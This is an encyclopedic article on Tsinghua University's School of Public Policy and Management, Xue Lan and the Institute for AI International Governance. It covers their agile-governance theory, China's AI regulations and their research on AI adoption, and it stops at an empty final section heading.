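# Tsinghua University's School of Public Policy and Management and Its Research on AI Governance

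## The school, its institutes and how their advice reaches the government

Tsinghua University's School of Public Policy and Management (SPPM), in Beijing, teaches and studies how governments work. Its professors, and the institutes they run elsewhere in the university, are among the main academic sources of advice on artificial intelligence (AI) policy in China. They write about AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, official bodies and informal norms through which a society steers the technology. They study how to make rules for technology that changes faster than legislation, how firms and public offices come to adopt AI, and how countries might cooperate against its most extreme risks. The best-known of these scholars is Xue Lan, a specialist in science policy who was dean from 2008 to 2018 and now heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG).

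Tsinghua founded the school in 2000, and the school's *About SPPM* describes it as the first graduate school of public policy in China. It has more than 60 faculty members and offers three degree programmes in Chinese and six master's programmes in English. It also trains serving officials, more than 80,000 by its own count, from central ministries down to local governments. In a brochure from some time after 2013, the school said that over 80 per cent of its teachers led advisory projects for central or local government.

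Xue was associate dean and then executive associate dean before he took over the school in 2008. Jiang Xiaojuan, an economist, succeeded him in November 2018. She had been deputy secretary-general of the State Council, China's cabinet, and sat on the standing committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature, according to the school's *Professer Jiang XiaoJuan was appointed Dean of the School of Public Policy* (2018). By 2022 the dean was Yang Bin, a vice president of the university, and Zhu Xufeng was executive dean, according to Tsinghua SPPM's account of that year's advisory board meeting. Zhu was dean by April 2024, according to Tsinghua SPPM's *The Appointment Ceremony for Iris Geva-May, the Distinguished Visiting Professor of Tsinghua* (2024). Tsinghua SPPM's *Management Team* still lists him as dean, with Xie Jin as party secretary.

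Zhu studies how experts influence Chinese policy. His Tsinghua University staff biography, *朱旭峰*, lists books including *The Rise of Think Tanks in China* (2013) and *The Politics of Expertise in China* (2019). He and Xue, who both advise the government, have published together on think tanks since 2007.

### The institutes around the school

With central government agencies, the school has set up research centres in fields ranging from rural studies to crisis management. One of these is the China Institute for Science and Technology Policy (CISTP), which Xue directs.

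Tsinghua approved I-AIIG in April 2020 as a university-level institute outside the school, so it draws on several departments. I-AIIG's *Overview* lists Xue as its head and Andrew Chi-Chih Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, as chair of its academic committee. Liang Zheng, who has written with Xue on innovation since at least 2012, is a vice dean. I-AIIG's *ZHU Xufeng* lists Zhu Xufeng, the school's present dean, among the research fellows.

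Two other Tsinghua bodies are separate from I-AIIG and the school but share people with I-AIIG. Xue has served as dean of Schwarzman College, which runs an international master's programme. The Center for International Security and Strategy, whose founding chair is the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, works on foreign and security policy. I-AIIG lists the Center's deputy director as one of its own vice deans. The organisational chart is therefore a poor guide to who talks to whom, since a report may carry one body's name while its authors hold posts, and have government contacts, at another.

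Much of I-AIIG's work is bringing people together. It holds the annual International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum, its main event, and publishes a report on the outcome. It also runs lectures, newsletters and a youth training camp on AI and the UN's development goals. Its partners include the Technical University of Munich, Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon and the International Telecommunication Union. In July 2026 I-AIIG and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance held an official side event in Geneva at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In September I-AIIG took part in a session in New York during the UN General Assembly. Its researchers also publish reports on governance and papers on public attitudes to AI and governments' use of it.

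The institute's stated aims are to raise Tsinghua's academic influence and to give "intellectual support for China's active engagement" in global AI governance. It is therefore a scholarly body with a diplomatic purpose, and its international activity is not by itself evidence that it influences rules in China.

### Xue Lan's career and his official posts

Xue earned a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University in 1991, was an assistant professor at George Washington University, and returned to China in 1996 to teach at Tsinghua. Since then he has worked on science and innovation policy and on crisis management. His publications on innovation policy range from a 1997 article on the reform of China's innovation system to a history of Chinese science and technology policy between 1978 and 2018. On crisis management, he and two colleagues published a book about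 crises in a China in transition in May 2003, during the SARS epidemic, and he later co-wrote a book on the fight against H1N1 influenza. The selected publications in Tsinghua SPPM's *XUE Lan* run to 2019, and none of their titles mentions AI. He came to AI after studying how states handle new technologies and sudden dangers, which partly explains why his writing on it focuses so much on speed, uncertainty and revision.

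His official posts look formidable in a list. Nearly all of them give him a hearing and no power to decide.

Xue's post most directly related to AI is chair of the national expert committee on the governance of new-generation AI, set up in 2019 under the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST). The committee has issued principles and ethical norms, but it cannot write binding rules or penalise companies. Xue is also a counsellor of the State Council, one of a group of consultants who may send proposals to the government, which is free to ignore them. His seat on the standing committee of the China Association for Science and Technology, the umbrella body of the country's scientific societies, also lets him express his views but gives him no authority over ministries.

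The closest Xue Lan comes to formal authority in the state system is co-convening the group of academics who assess public administration as a discipline for the State Council's committee on academic degrees. That role gives him influence in his own profession but not over AI companies. Schwarzman College's *薛 澜* (2022) lists him as a member of two international advisory bodies: the UN's Committee of Experts on Public Administration and the first Leadership Panel of the Internet Governance Forum, a UN discussion forum that makes no rules.

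The school says he has also lectured at two study sessions of the Politburo, the small group of leaders at the top of the Communist Party, in 2003 and 2011. Few academics have such direct access to the leadership. But a lecture only presents ideas to the leaders, who make the decisions, and both sessions took place well before the party turned its attention to AI.

Some of these posts may no longer be current. The college's biography is dated 31 October 2022, and fixed-term seats, such as those at the UN, may have lapsed since. It already omits some older appointments. SASE, an international association that studies economy and society, once listed him on the State Council's expert committee on emergency management, and Columbia Global Centers' *Lan Xue* lists him on a national committee for strategic consultation and on an advisory group of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies.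 The expert committee on AI appears in both the older and newer biographies, and I-AIIG still names him as the committee's head.

### Who makes AI rules in China

A handful of state bodies hold the power that these posts lack. The National People's Congress passes laws. The State Council oversees the ministries and would have to submit any national AI law to the Congress. Below them, ministries and agencies write narrower regulations in their own fields, including China's first binding rules on AI.

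The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which mainly controls online content, took the lead. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington, reconstructs how it worked. The CAC pressed its concerns on the highest bodies, such as the party's Central Committee. Once the Central Committee had approved an issue for regulation, the CAC drafted the text, often with help from experts at institutes attached to other ministries. It then had other agencies co-sign the final version, which gave them a stake in the rules and added their means of enforcement to its own.

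The signatures on the regulations show roughly which agencies mattered. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the Ministry of Public Security signed both the 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms and the 2022 regulation on synthetic media. The market regulator signed only the first, and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) signed neither.

This was awkward for Xue's committee, which answers to MOST. The ministry had played a large part in the national AI plan of 2017 and had followed it with committees and statements of principle. But it deals with research and development, and the party's first worries about AI concerned news feeds and deepfakes, so the ministry played a smaller role just as rules began to be legally binding. Sheehan's table of notable Chinese AI policies, which runs to April 2023, includes two documents from the committee, one from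 2019 and one from September 2021. The CAC issued the first major binding regulation on algorithms three months after the second document.

MOST's advisers could still contribute when the ministry had a secondary role. Sheehan notes that the CAC draws on scholars from think tanks affiliated with MOST as well as MIIT, so a Tsinghua professor could reach the drafters even if MOST did not sign the final rules. It is hard to say how often this happened, since the drafting takes place in private.

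### The policy funnel

Sheehan explains where scholars contribute with a model he calls a policy funnel, in which an idea passes through four layers on its way to becoming a regulation. He built the model by working backwards from finished regulations, separating out their terms and requirements and looking for the earlier sources of each in state media, academic writing and company publications.

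The top layer consists of events in the world. A new technical capability, a new business model or a social grievance creates a problem, while economic conditions limit the acceptable remedies. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 triggered the rules on generative AI.

The next layer is ideology, which includes the priorities of Xi Jinping, China's leader, and the party's general outlook. It determines what kind of problem officials consider the event to be and which responses they rule out. Xi said in a 2018 speech that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, which gave officials a direction but left the details to them. Sheehan thinks Xi has not personally managed AI regulation, because state media had not credited him with directing it and the rules are less uncompromising than policies he has personally championed, such as "zero COVID". This evidence is indirect, so the conclusion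 calls for some caution, but Sheehan could also often trace individual provisions to think tanks or academics, which supports it.

The third layer, which Sheehan calls the "world of ideas", is where the Tsinghua scholars work. Academics, AI scientists, journalists and corporate lobbyists argue there over what the problem is and what to do about it. The fourth is the party and state bureaucracy, where officials turn some of those proposals into regulations and compete over who gets to do so. Ideas can move in both directions between these layers, so a draft can go back to the scholars, change, and return to the ministry. Up to 2023, most activity on AI took place in these two lower layers.

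Debate in the third layer has political limits. Few participants will go against the party's ideology, and a proposal that contradicts Xi's stated wishes has no chance. These limits leave almost nothing to discuss in public on a subject such as Taiwan. AI regulation left more room for debate, probably, according to Sheehan, because the questions were technical and so new that ministries and state-owned companies did not yet have positions to defend.

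He singles out two institutions in this debate. He calls the China Academy for Information and Communication Technology, a think tank under MIIT whose staff had worked closely with the CAC, "particularly influential". He then cites I-AIIG for reports that drew lessons for China from the regulation of algorithms abroad. He also names four scholars: Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and Xue and Liang of Tsinghua.

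Sheehan knows the Chinese debate well, so this is good evidence of Xue and Liang's standing, but it is weaker evidence that they influenced regulation, because his paper ties no particular clause to them or their institute. The two examples he sketches of ideas moving through the funnel began with others. Academics and journalists who documented the dangerous conditions of food delivery riders helped to put protections for workers into the 2021 regulation. The technology company Tencent popularised the term "deep synthesis", a blander name for deepfakes that ended up in the title of the 2022 regulation.

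Later events supported the part of the model that concerns scholars. In April 2023 the CAC published a draft regulation on generative AI that required developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data and their systems' output, a standard that no developer could meet. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) recounts that Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposed amendments, while Baidu and other companies quietly lobbied for similar changes. The final version of July 2023 was softer and reflected many of the scholars' suggestions. The leadership also had its own reasons to soften the rules, since it was alarmed by a weak economy and a technological lag behind the United States. One cannot cleanly separate the scholars' influence from these concerns or from the companies' lobbying.

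The bureaucratic layer has changed more. Singer and Sheehan treat MOST as the key agency from 2017 to early 2020, when the expert committee was formed, and the CAC as the dominant one from then until late 2022. After that, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, gained influence alongside the CAC. It was listed second among the seven signatories of the final generative AI rules, and the order of signatures is one way Chinese officials measure rank. Singer and Sheehan list the key agencies as "TBD" for the period that began with the success of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in early 2025.

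They also describe a government that had begun to treat AI as a matter of national security, to the point that some DeepSeek employees reportedly had to surrender their passports. If that continues, the room for open debate that Sheehan found in 2023 could shrink, since it depended on AI being a new and fairly technical subject. The government has also put off the comprehensive AI law that Sheehan thought might appear in draft by 2024. The delay puts the Tsinghua scholars at a particular disadvantage, because a national law would have to pass through the State Council, which Xue advises and where Jiang once worked, whereas piecemeal regulation is drafted by agencies in which neither has held a post.

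## Agile governance and China's AI rules

Piecemeal regulation is nonetheless close to what the Tsinghua scholars' own theory recommends. The theory starts from the pacing problem, which is that technology changes faster than governments can make rules for it. The problem is much older than AI. In *Agile Governance*, a June 2026 interview, the podcast host Kaiser Kuo reminded Xue that cars were on the road before anyone had thought of speed limits or driving licences.

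Xue answered that AI is still a special case. New frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, now appear every few weeks. AI also affects every part of life, whereas biotechnology matters only in some sectors. ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months, as Zeng Xiong, Liang Zheng and Zhang Hui (2024) point out in *人工智能软法治理的优化进路*, a paper on improving non-binding rules for AI. Harm that spreads that fast is hard to reverse by the time a regulator has understood it.

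### Xue's three elements

Xue proposes agile governance as an alternative to the usual way of writing regulations. He told Kuo that by the time regulators have reviewed all the evidence, closed every gap and taken the text through experts, stakeholders and due process, the technology has changed. He summarized the three elements of agile governance in April 2026, on a panel about AI risk convened by the US senator Bernie Sanders and transcribed in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. He said regulators should act quickly and fill the holes later, rather than try to be comprehensive and accurate. They should also work with companies to find the risks instead of playing cat and mouse with them, and avoid heavy punishment where it may not work, "except for clear danger to public interest".

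The case for partnership is that regulators lack information. Jiang Xiaojuan, the school's former dean, argues in *分布式 AI治理* (2025), an article on distributed AI governance, that they understand complicated uses of AI far less well than the people and organisations involved in them. The elements also support each other. It would be unfair to punish a company severely under a rule that its drafters knew to be incomplete, and a company that expects a ruinous fine will not volunteer what is wrong with its product. But the approach then depends heavily on the exception for clear dangers to the public. Someone has to decide what counts as one, and in China the party makes the final decision.

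Agile governance includes binding rules as well as soft law, meaning guidance without legal force, such as principles and voluntary commitments. In China, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to sway opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC. Xue told the Sanders panel that soft law is one layer of a system that China has built through "learning-by-doing". In his account, the committee's principles came first, then general laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, then regulations for particular technologies, with safety commitments by companies alongside. However, the Cybersecurity Law took effect in June 2017, two years before the principles.

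The EU chose a single AI Act that sorts uses of AI into tiers of risk. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, well before ChatGPT was released. Zeng, Liang and Zhang doubt that such tiers can work for general-purpose models, because nobody can list in advance what people will use one for. In autumn 2025 the Commission announced that it would revise the act before it was fully in force. According to The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), commentators saw pressure from the Trump administration behind the decision. If they are right, the decision is weak support for agile governance, because the Commission was giving way to a trading partner rather than updating a rule it had found to be out of date.

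### Where the idea came from

The term was in use before Xue wrote about it. The World Economic Forum (2018) launched a global initiative on agile governance in January 2018. Its white paper that year, *Agile Governance*, defines the idea as adaptive, human-centred, inclusive and sustainable policymaking that governments no longer do alone. Xue's version is narrower and more practical. The Forum imagined governments, companies and civil society making policy together, while the partnership in Xue's three elements includes only the regulator and the regulated company.

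His expert committee put agile governance into a national document in June 2019. *Toward agile governance*, his paper with his Tsinghua colleague Zhao Jing on regulating emerging industries, followed in August.

In *人工智能敏捷治理实践*, Xue, Jia Kai and Zhao (2024) observe that agility had become the consensus in AI governance, but regulators had little guidance on how to achieve it. Government agencies work through hierarchies, which cope badly with uncertainty. The paper compares how different AI industries develop and innovate, derives the dimensions along which their risks differ, and matches these to a full range of policy tools. A regulator would classify an application by the features of its industry, then choose a combination of the tools matched to that class.

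This may be the most useful part of the theory, because it offers a reason for treating some applications lightly and others severely. It came after the 2023 regulation on generative AI, which already promised supervision by category and grade. Official documents had also already called for agile governance, including China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 and a safety framework from the national cybersecurity standards committee in September 2024. Wang Jiangping, a former vice-minister of industry and information technology, made a similar case in China Daily's *Agility key to effective artificial intelligence governance* (2026).

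### The committee's principles and norms

The committee published its eight principles for responsible AI four months after its founding, going by the dates in CGTN's *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (2019). The principles are harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusion and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance.

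The agile governance principle, as translated in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), is surprisingly bland. It calls for respecting the "natural laws" of AI development, resolving risks while promoting innovation, continuously improving management, and researching the dangers of more advanced AI. Xue's three elements are more specific, since the principle contains nothing about issuing incomplete rules, working with companies or sparing them heavy penalties.

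In September 2021 the committee added its Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence, with six basic requirements and 18 specific ones for those who manage, develop, supply or use AI. The most demanding requirement is for human control, and it came years before loss of control became a common topic in Chinese policy. According to the translation in *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, people must have the right to refuse an AI service, and to withdraw from it or shut the system down at any time. AI must stay "always under human control", and humans bear ultimate responsibility for it.

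Neither document is binding. The entry for *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) in AGORA, a database of AI policy, describes the principles as "aspirational", and CSET notes that the norms specify no enforcement or penalties. Zeng, Liang and Zhang think that state policy of this kind prompted Megvii, Alibaba and Tencent to write ethical codes and set up ethics committees. This is only partly right, because Tencent issued its principles in 2018, before the 2019 principles, according to *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021), a study by MERICS, a German institute that specialises in China. It is also unclear what the committees do. Zeng, Liang and Zhang found no published review case or transparency report from any of them, and MERICS reports that one foreigner whom Megvii listed as a member said he had never joined.

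In 2023 the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) and other departments issued binding trial measures that require organisations doing ethically sensitive research, including on AI, to set up review committees. Zeng, Liang and Zhang wanted the government to implement the measures quickly so that companies could not use ethical principles to avoid regulation.

### From deepfakes to chatbots

The CAC finalised its deep synthesis regulation on 25 November 2022. Providers had to label machine-generated images and video, and to tell users to get consent from anyone whose face or voice they altered. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later. The regulation covered software that generates text, but its drafters had been thinking mainly of deepfakes, and the CAC began work on a second one. It published a draft on 11 April 2023, took comments for a month, and issued the final Interim Measures on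 13 July.

| | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Development and use of generative AI for services to the public | Exempts those who develop or use it without serving the public in China |
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
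| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months | Remove the content and correct the model, with no fixed deadline |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan where no other law applies | No separate fines |

All these changes favoured the companies, but providers still had to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites people to subvert the state.

This fits Xue's description well. Regulators issued the regulation quickly, labeled it interim, gave companies a say in it and dropped the fines. But the same would be true if the agency had simply overreached in April and backed down in July under pressure from industry and from leaders worried about the economy. The draft was hardly agile either, because requiring all training data to be true is an attempt to get everything right at once. Singer and Sheehan trace none of the changes to Xue, Liang or their institutes.

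Labelling is better evidence that regulators were following a method. The 2022 regulation required it and the 2023 one repeated the requirement. Platforms such as Zhihu and Douyin then wrote their own labelling rules and built tools to apply them, and Zeng, Liang and Zhang predicted that these practices would influence national technical standards. In March 2025 the CAC and other agencies issued detailed labelling measures together with a mandatory national standard. If the platforms' experience shaped that standard, as seems likely, then the state issued an incomplete rule, let companies work out the details, and made the results part of the standard.

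AI companions, chatbots that imitate a human personality, were a more recent test. The CAC published draft measures in December 2025, and the final version followed in April 2026. Zeng Yi, an AI scientist who sits on the expert committee with Xue, told the Sanders panel that ten ministries had issued it jointly, that it restricts close, human-like interaction with children, and that it builds on earlier rules about children's data. The pace and piecemeal approach were similar to 2023, but this time officials saw a danger to a vulnerable group and restricted the product, consistent with Xue's exception.

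### Soft law, hard law and the missing AI law

Liang and his co-authors think soft law on AI has to come before hard law, such as a general AI law. Hard law, which the state can enforce, takes years to pass, is difficult to amend, and has to define what it regulates more exactly than anyone can define the uses of a large model. Soft law can serve as a trial run in which regulators and companies test a rule, correct it, and turn it into hard law when it has matured. Other guidance fills gaps that legislation leaves open.

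They openly acknowledge that soft law has worked badly. They cite a 2021 Arizona State University survey that found 634 soft-law programmes on AI worldwide, about 60 per cent of which had published no means of enforcement. In China, industry associations issue pledges too general for companies to apply, and insiders draft technical standards with little input from small firms. Soft law can even be illegal. In July 2023 sixteen carmakers, including BYD and Tesla, signed a pledge not to disrupt the market with abnormal prices, and their association had to delete the clause because it conflicted with the spirit of antitrust law.

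Zeng, Liang and Zhang want soft and hard law to work together. Regulators would review voluntary codes for legality, legislation would cite existing technical standards, and outside auditors would certify compliance. Companies that had followed the codes would face lighter penalties. In their view, agile governance still needs a basis in statute, and they want China to speed up its AI legislation.

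Jiang is less hopeful about statutes. In her 2025 article, she argues that governments have spent a decade trying to build universal, law-based regimes for AI with little success, because such regimes fit neither the way AI develops nor the incentives of those involved. She would prefer many local communities of companies and users, each following shared rules, with technical tools to verify compliance. Reputation, competition and the opinion of other engineers would attract members. The state would reserve its powers for serious threats to safety, ethics and values.

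The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft AI law for submission to the legislature. Meanwhile, a group of legal scholars led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law in August 2023, which proposed a national AI office and permits for a "negative list" of risky uses. Zhang Linghan and other legal scholars published a rival draft in March 2024. The State Council's 2025 plan no longer listed the law.

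The idea has since revived. *中国人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the June issue of the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, reports that China has committed to more research on AI legislation and to moving ahead with drafting. In the meantime, the government has amended existing law. In a speech published in July 2026 and included in Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), Xue listed the revised Cybersecurity Law, which now covers AI, and the separate regulations on deep synthesis and generative AI among China's instruments, but did not mention a general AI law.

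### Objections and replies

Angela Zhang, a legal scholar who studies Chinese regulation, argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the recent rules give the public little protection. She sees them mainly as a signal to the industry that the government wants it to grow, and as a way to help coordinate the parties involved. She thinks this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage, but with the risk that regulation will lag until there is an accident.

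The changes of July 2023 support her view, and partnership with industry has had similar results elsewhere. According to the OECD's *Regulating for the future*, rules that industry leads or helps to lead have at times left the public "ill-protected". Even the World Economic Forum (2019) admitted that companies had used regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised spaces for testing new products, as marketing tools.

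In an interview that Tsinghua SPPM republished in March 2024, Liang defended regulation by saying that clear red lines make development less risky for the industry. That answers companies that find the rules too strict, but it does not quite address the point here. The measures on AI companions are a better reply. But some of the protection that Chinese consumers enjoy came from outside the partnership. Public anger over data collection and a successful lawsuit against a Hangzhou wildlife park that had introduced facial recognition preceded tighter rules on biometric data, according to MERICS, though those rules restrict companies far more than they restrict the state.

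Adding rules after problems appear makes sense only if the damage can be repaired. Xue seems to accept this limit. In a July 2026 interview translated by Pekingnology (2026), he praised China for introducing rules quickly when a problem emerges, but also called advance preparation essential because AI can hit a society like a tsunami.

Companies complain instead that they cannot plan around rules that keep changing. As a small example of the confusion, Zeng, Liang and Zhang note that China's 2021 rules on car data count heart rhythm as biometric information, while the national standards on biometrics do not, so a carmaker that follows the standards may misjudge what the law covers. Yao Xu of Fudan University told Southern People Weekly in 2026 that clear rules reduce uncertainty and so help innovation. That is true, but it is an argument for settling the rules, which conflicts with a method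 based on continually revising them. Notice periods and fixed review dates would help. The 2023 measures are called interim but contain no date for review or expiry.

The crackdown on technology companies is harder to reconcile with Xue's model. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. In April 2021 they fined the online retailer Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, and in July they ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi. Kuo's interview raises the question of whether this was a failure of the model or another kind of agility. By Xue's definition it was mostly a failure, because the state moved fast but treated companies as opponents and punished them heavily. A defender could say that monopoly and careless handling of data were clear dangers to the public. But if the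 exception for clear dangers is that broad, companies have little reason to trust the partnership.

Kuo also wondered whether agile governance can work outside China, and parts of it plainly can. The World Economic Forum's *'Agile governance' could redesign policy on data protection. Here's why that matters* (2022) counts more than 100 examples worldwide, although its definition is broad enough to include industry self-regulation. Ling Bin and Ma Runyi (2025), legal scholars at Peking University, find what they call partner-style regulation in both China and Britain, in contrast to paternal control in the EU and a night-watchman state in America.

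Other governments would find the speed of China's rulemaking harder to copy. The CAC went from a draft to a binding regulation in three months without a legislative vote, and it had little reason to fear that a court would strike the regulation down. Chinese regulators can also go easy on fines because they can withhold approval from a service and because companies remember the 2021 crackdown on the technology industry. A government that copied this leniency without having those powers would end up with something much closer to deregulation.

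## Research on how AI is adopted in industry, work and government

Besides AI regulation, the Tsinghua scholars have studied how companies, public offices and ordinary people come to use AI, beginning with quantitative research.

### The 2018 report

In July 2018 CISTP, the science policy centre that Xue directs, published the *China AI Development Report 2018*, which compared China with other countries by counting papers, patents, specialists, companies and investment. Xue presented the results at the World Peace Forum, according to CNAS (2019), the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. China Banking News' *China Accounts for 70% of Global Artificial Intelligence Funding* (2018) and China IP News' *China Busiest in Mapping AI Patents* also reported its figures, of which these are the main ones for China and the United States:

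| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers, 1997–2017 | 369,588 | 327,034 |
| Highly cited papers | 2,349 | 2,241 |
| AI specialists, end of 2017 | 18,232 | 28,536 |
| Top specialists | 977 | 5,518 |
| AI companies | 1,011 | 2,028 |

China also held the most patents, slightly ahead of the United States and Japan.

Chinese companies raised $27.7 billion in AI investment in 2017, about 70 per cent of the world total, but in only 369 of the year's 1,208 deals. Their deals averaged about $75 million, against $14 million elsewhere. The sum was nearly eight times the size of China's AI market that year, which CISTP put at 23.7 billion yuan, or about $3.5 billion. Either investors were paying for future growth, or the total included large companies for which AI was a small part of the business.

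CISTP identified the top specialists by h-index. A researcher with an h-index of 30, for example, has 30 papers with at least 30 citations each. About 5 per cent of the Chinese specialists qualified, compared with 19 per cent of the Americans. The h-index favours long academic careers, so it probably missed many good young engineers in both countries.

CISTP counted papers as highly cited if they were in the top 1 per cent of their field, but it defined the field as the whole of computer science, as Cady and Etzioni of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence point out in *China May Overtake US in AI Research* (2019). An AI paper could therefore qualify because AI was a fashionable branch of computer science, even if other AI researchers thought the paper ordinary. Cady and Etzioni compared AI papers only with each other and looked at the most-cited tenth. By that measure the United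 States was still just ahead in 2018, with 29 per cent of the papers to China's 26.5, though they expected China to catch up in 2020. Their method was also rough, because it treated any institution with a .com or .edu web address as American.

It is unclear how many of the papers were purely Chinese, because findings on international collaboration are hard to reconcile. CNAS quotes CISTP's finding that more than half of China's AI papers were international joint publications. But Cady and Etzioni found that only 5.6 per cent of Chinese papers also had an American affiliation. A report by the publisher Elsevier also described Chinese AI researchers as "relatively isolated", according to Caixin Global's *China is Top Producer of AI Papers, But Researchers Are ‘Isolated’* (2019).

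Counts of companies depend even more on definitions. A report from two research bodies under MOST included figures of 3,341 AI companies in China and 4,567 in the United States for 2018, according to the journalist Zhu Shenshen. The Chinese figure is three times CISTP's. The United States has less than one and a half times as many companies as China in these figures, compared with twice as many in CISTP's.

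Abroad, China's AI funding caused the most alarm. Axios (2018) wrote that it was "threatening to rob the U.S. of its tenuous AI lead". Reporters closer to China gave more weight to the shortage of talent, as in Deng's *China’s AI industry gets the most funding, but lags the US* (2018) and the technology site Synced's *New Report Says Chinese AI is Rich in Funding but Short on* (2018). CNAS cited the report, and Xue's briefing on it, as evidence that China's leaders believed they had reached the top rank in AI. A university study is weak evidence of what leaders believe, although CNAS also drew on meetings in China. CNAS also quoted CISTP's admission that China was weak in hardware, algorithms and top talent.

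The admission has held up better than the investment ranking. In 2024, private investment in AI was $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, according to the website Meta-Guide. These figures exclude state money, so they are not directly comparable with CISTP's, but China plainly no longer has the lead in private funding that CISTP reported. China has been catching up in talent, according to TMTPost's *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (2025), which covers a study of a decade of research papers.

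### Xue's argument from the car

A country can lead in all these counts without its hospitals or factories getting much use out of AI. Xue addressed this gap in a speech published in July 2026, which Pekingnology translated. He criticized technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. He thinks it underlies predictions that better models will bring trillions of dollars in growth more or less automatically.

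He gives two examples where good technology was not enough for adoption. Several years ago, reports suggested that AI could read medical images more accurately than doctors, but hospitals still had to decide who would be responsible for a fatal mistake. When his group went on a research trip to the United States, officials at the California Public Utilities Commission told them that self-driving technology was ready for long-haul trucking, where routes are simple and tired drivers cause accidents. The officials did not expect it to spread quickly, because the truck drivers' unions strongly opposed it.

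Xue's alternative comes from science and technology studies, which examines how technologies and societies affect each other. He argues that technology and society coevolve. A new tool changes how an organisation works, and the organisation adapts the tool to its needs, so a bank develops AI to manage risk while Google develops it to find information. Law and culture also shape technology, on a larger scale. The EU's data protection regulation, for example, limits what data developers can use.

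The car is his main example. For the first decade or two after Karl Benz built his prototype, cars were luxuries for the rich, and most transport still relied on horses. Between about 1910 and 1945 Ford made cars cheap enough for the middle class, and governments built roads fit for them. Longer journeys created demand for petrol stations. Families who could not pay in cash needed loans and insurance, and accidents led to driving licences, traffic lights and traffic law. Each addition made a car more useful, which sold more cars and paid for more additions. After the Second World War the car reshaped American society, as families moved to the suburbs and shopping malls followed them. The need for oil also changed relations between countries.

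Xue dates the Model T to 1913, but Ford launched it in 1908 and introduced the moving assembly line in 1913. The assembly line is a better example than the one he gives, because it changed how people worked and did a great deal to make the same car affordable.

Today's language models, he suggests, are like the engines of the early cars. What they lack is a sociotechnical system, meaning the infrastructure, institutions, organisations and habits that make a technology usable. He divides what AI needs into three kinds of infrastructure:

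- Physical infrastructure includes chips, data centres, stores of good data, fast networks and a reliable supply of electricity.
- Institutions and governance cover who owns data and may share it, who is liable when a system fails, and how auditors test and certify it.
- Organisational and cultural systems include the way work is divided between people and machines, the skills people learn, and how far they trust AI.

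Xue compares technical standards for accessing AI models to traffic signals because the standards let different companies' systems work together.

The argument is strongest on liability. Making a model more accurate doesn't settle who pays when it is wrong, so a hospital may reasonably hold off on using a system that outperforms its doctors. The trucking example supports a slightly different point, because the unions' opposition was a conflict of interests that better infrastructure would not have removed. Drivers might want compensation or a veto, and Xue's three kinds of infrastructure include neither.

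Cars were also more expensive and slower to spread than chatbots. They needed new roads, whereas a chatbot runs on phones and networks that people already have, so ChatGPT could spread quickly with hardly any of the institutions on Xue's list in place.

### How far adoption has gone

This matters for his claim that "successful large-scale adoption remains the exception". Xue seems to mean that few organisations have rebuilt their work around AI and benefited from it. If adoption just meant that very many people use AI, the claim would be wrong, because ChatGPT already had very many users by early 2023. He argues that AI simply inserted into existing workflows will have very limited effects, and that many companies have invested heavily for disappointing returns. But he gives no adoption rates, and his evidence on returns comes from consulting firms that he does not name.

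He gave an example of successful adoption in a speech of April 2024, reported by Geopolitechs (2024). He said that a factory of the machinery maker Sany Heavy Industry had used AI to raise its manufacturing efficiency by 185 per cent and cut its production cycle from 30 days to seven. A single showcase factory does not show how common adoption is.

Descriptions of China in 2026 support parts of his claim but do not quantify it. I-AIIG's *Governance of the AI Industry and Industrial Applications* (2026), a research agenda from January, describes a move "from experimentation to large-scale deployment" but lists uneven adoption across sectors among the problems to study. China Policy's *AI follows a 'mass route' with stronger application potential* describes the rapid rise of OpenClaw, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks for its user). OpenClaw spread from developers to industry and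 local governments. Local governments began to write it into their AI policies while the central authorities, wary of the cybersecurity risks, had not yet issued unified rules. Adoption came before the institutions in this case, which does not refute coevolution but shows that a missing institution need not hold a technology back for long.

### Public offices, jobs and attitudes

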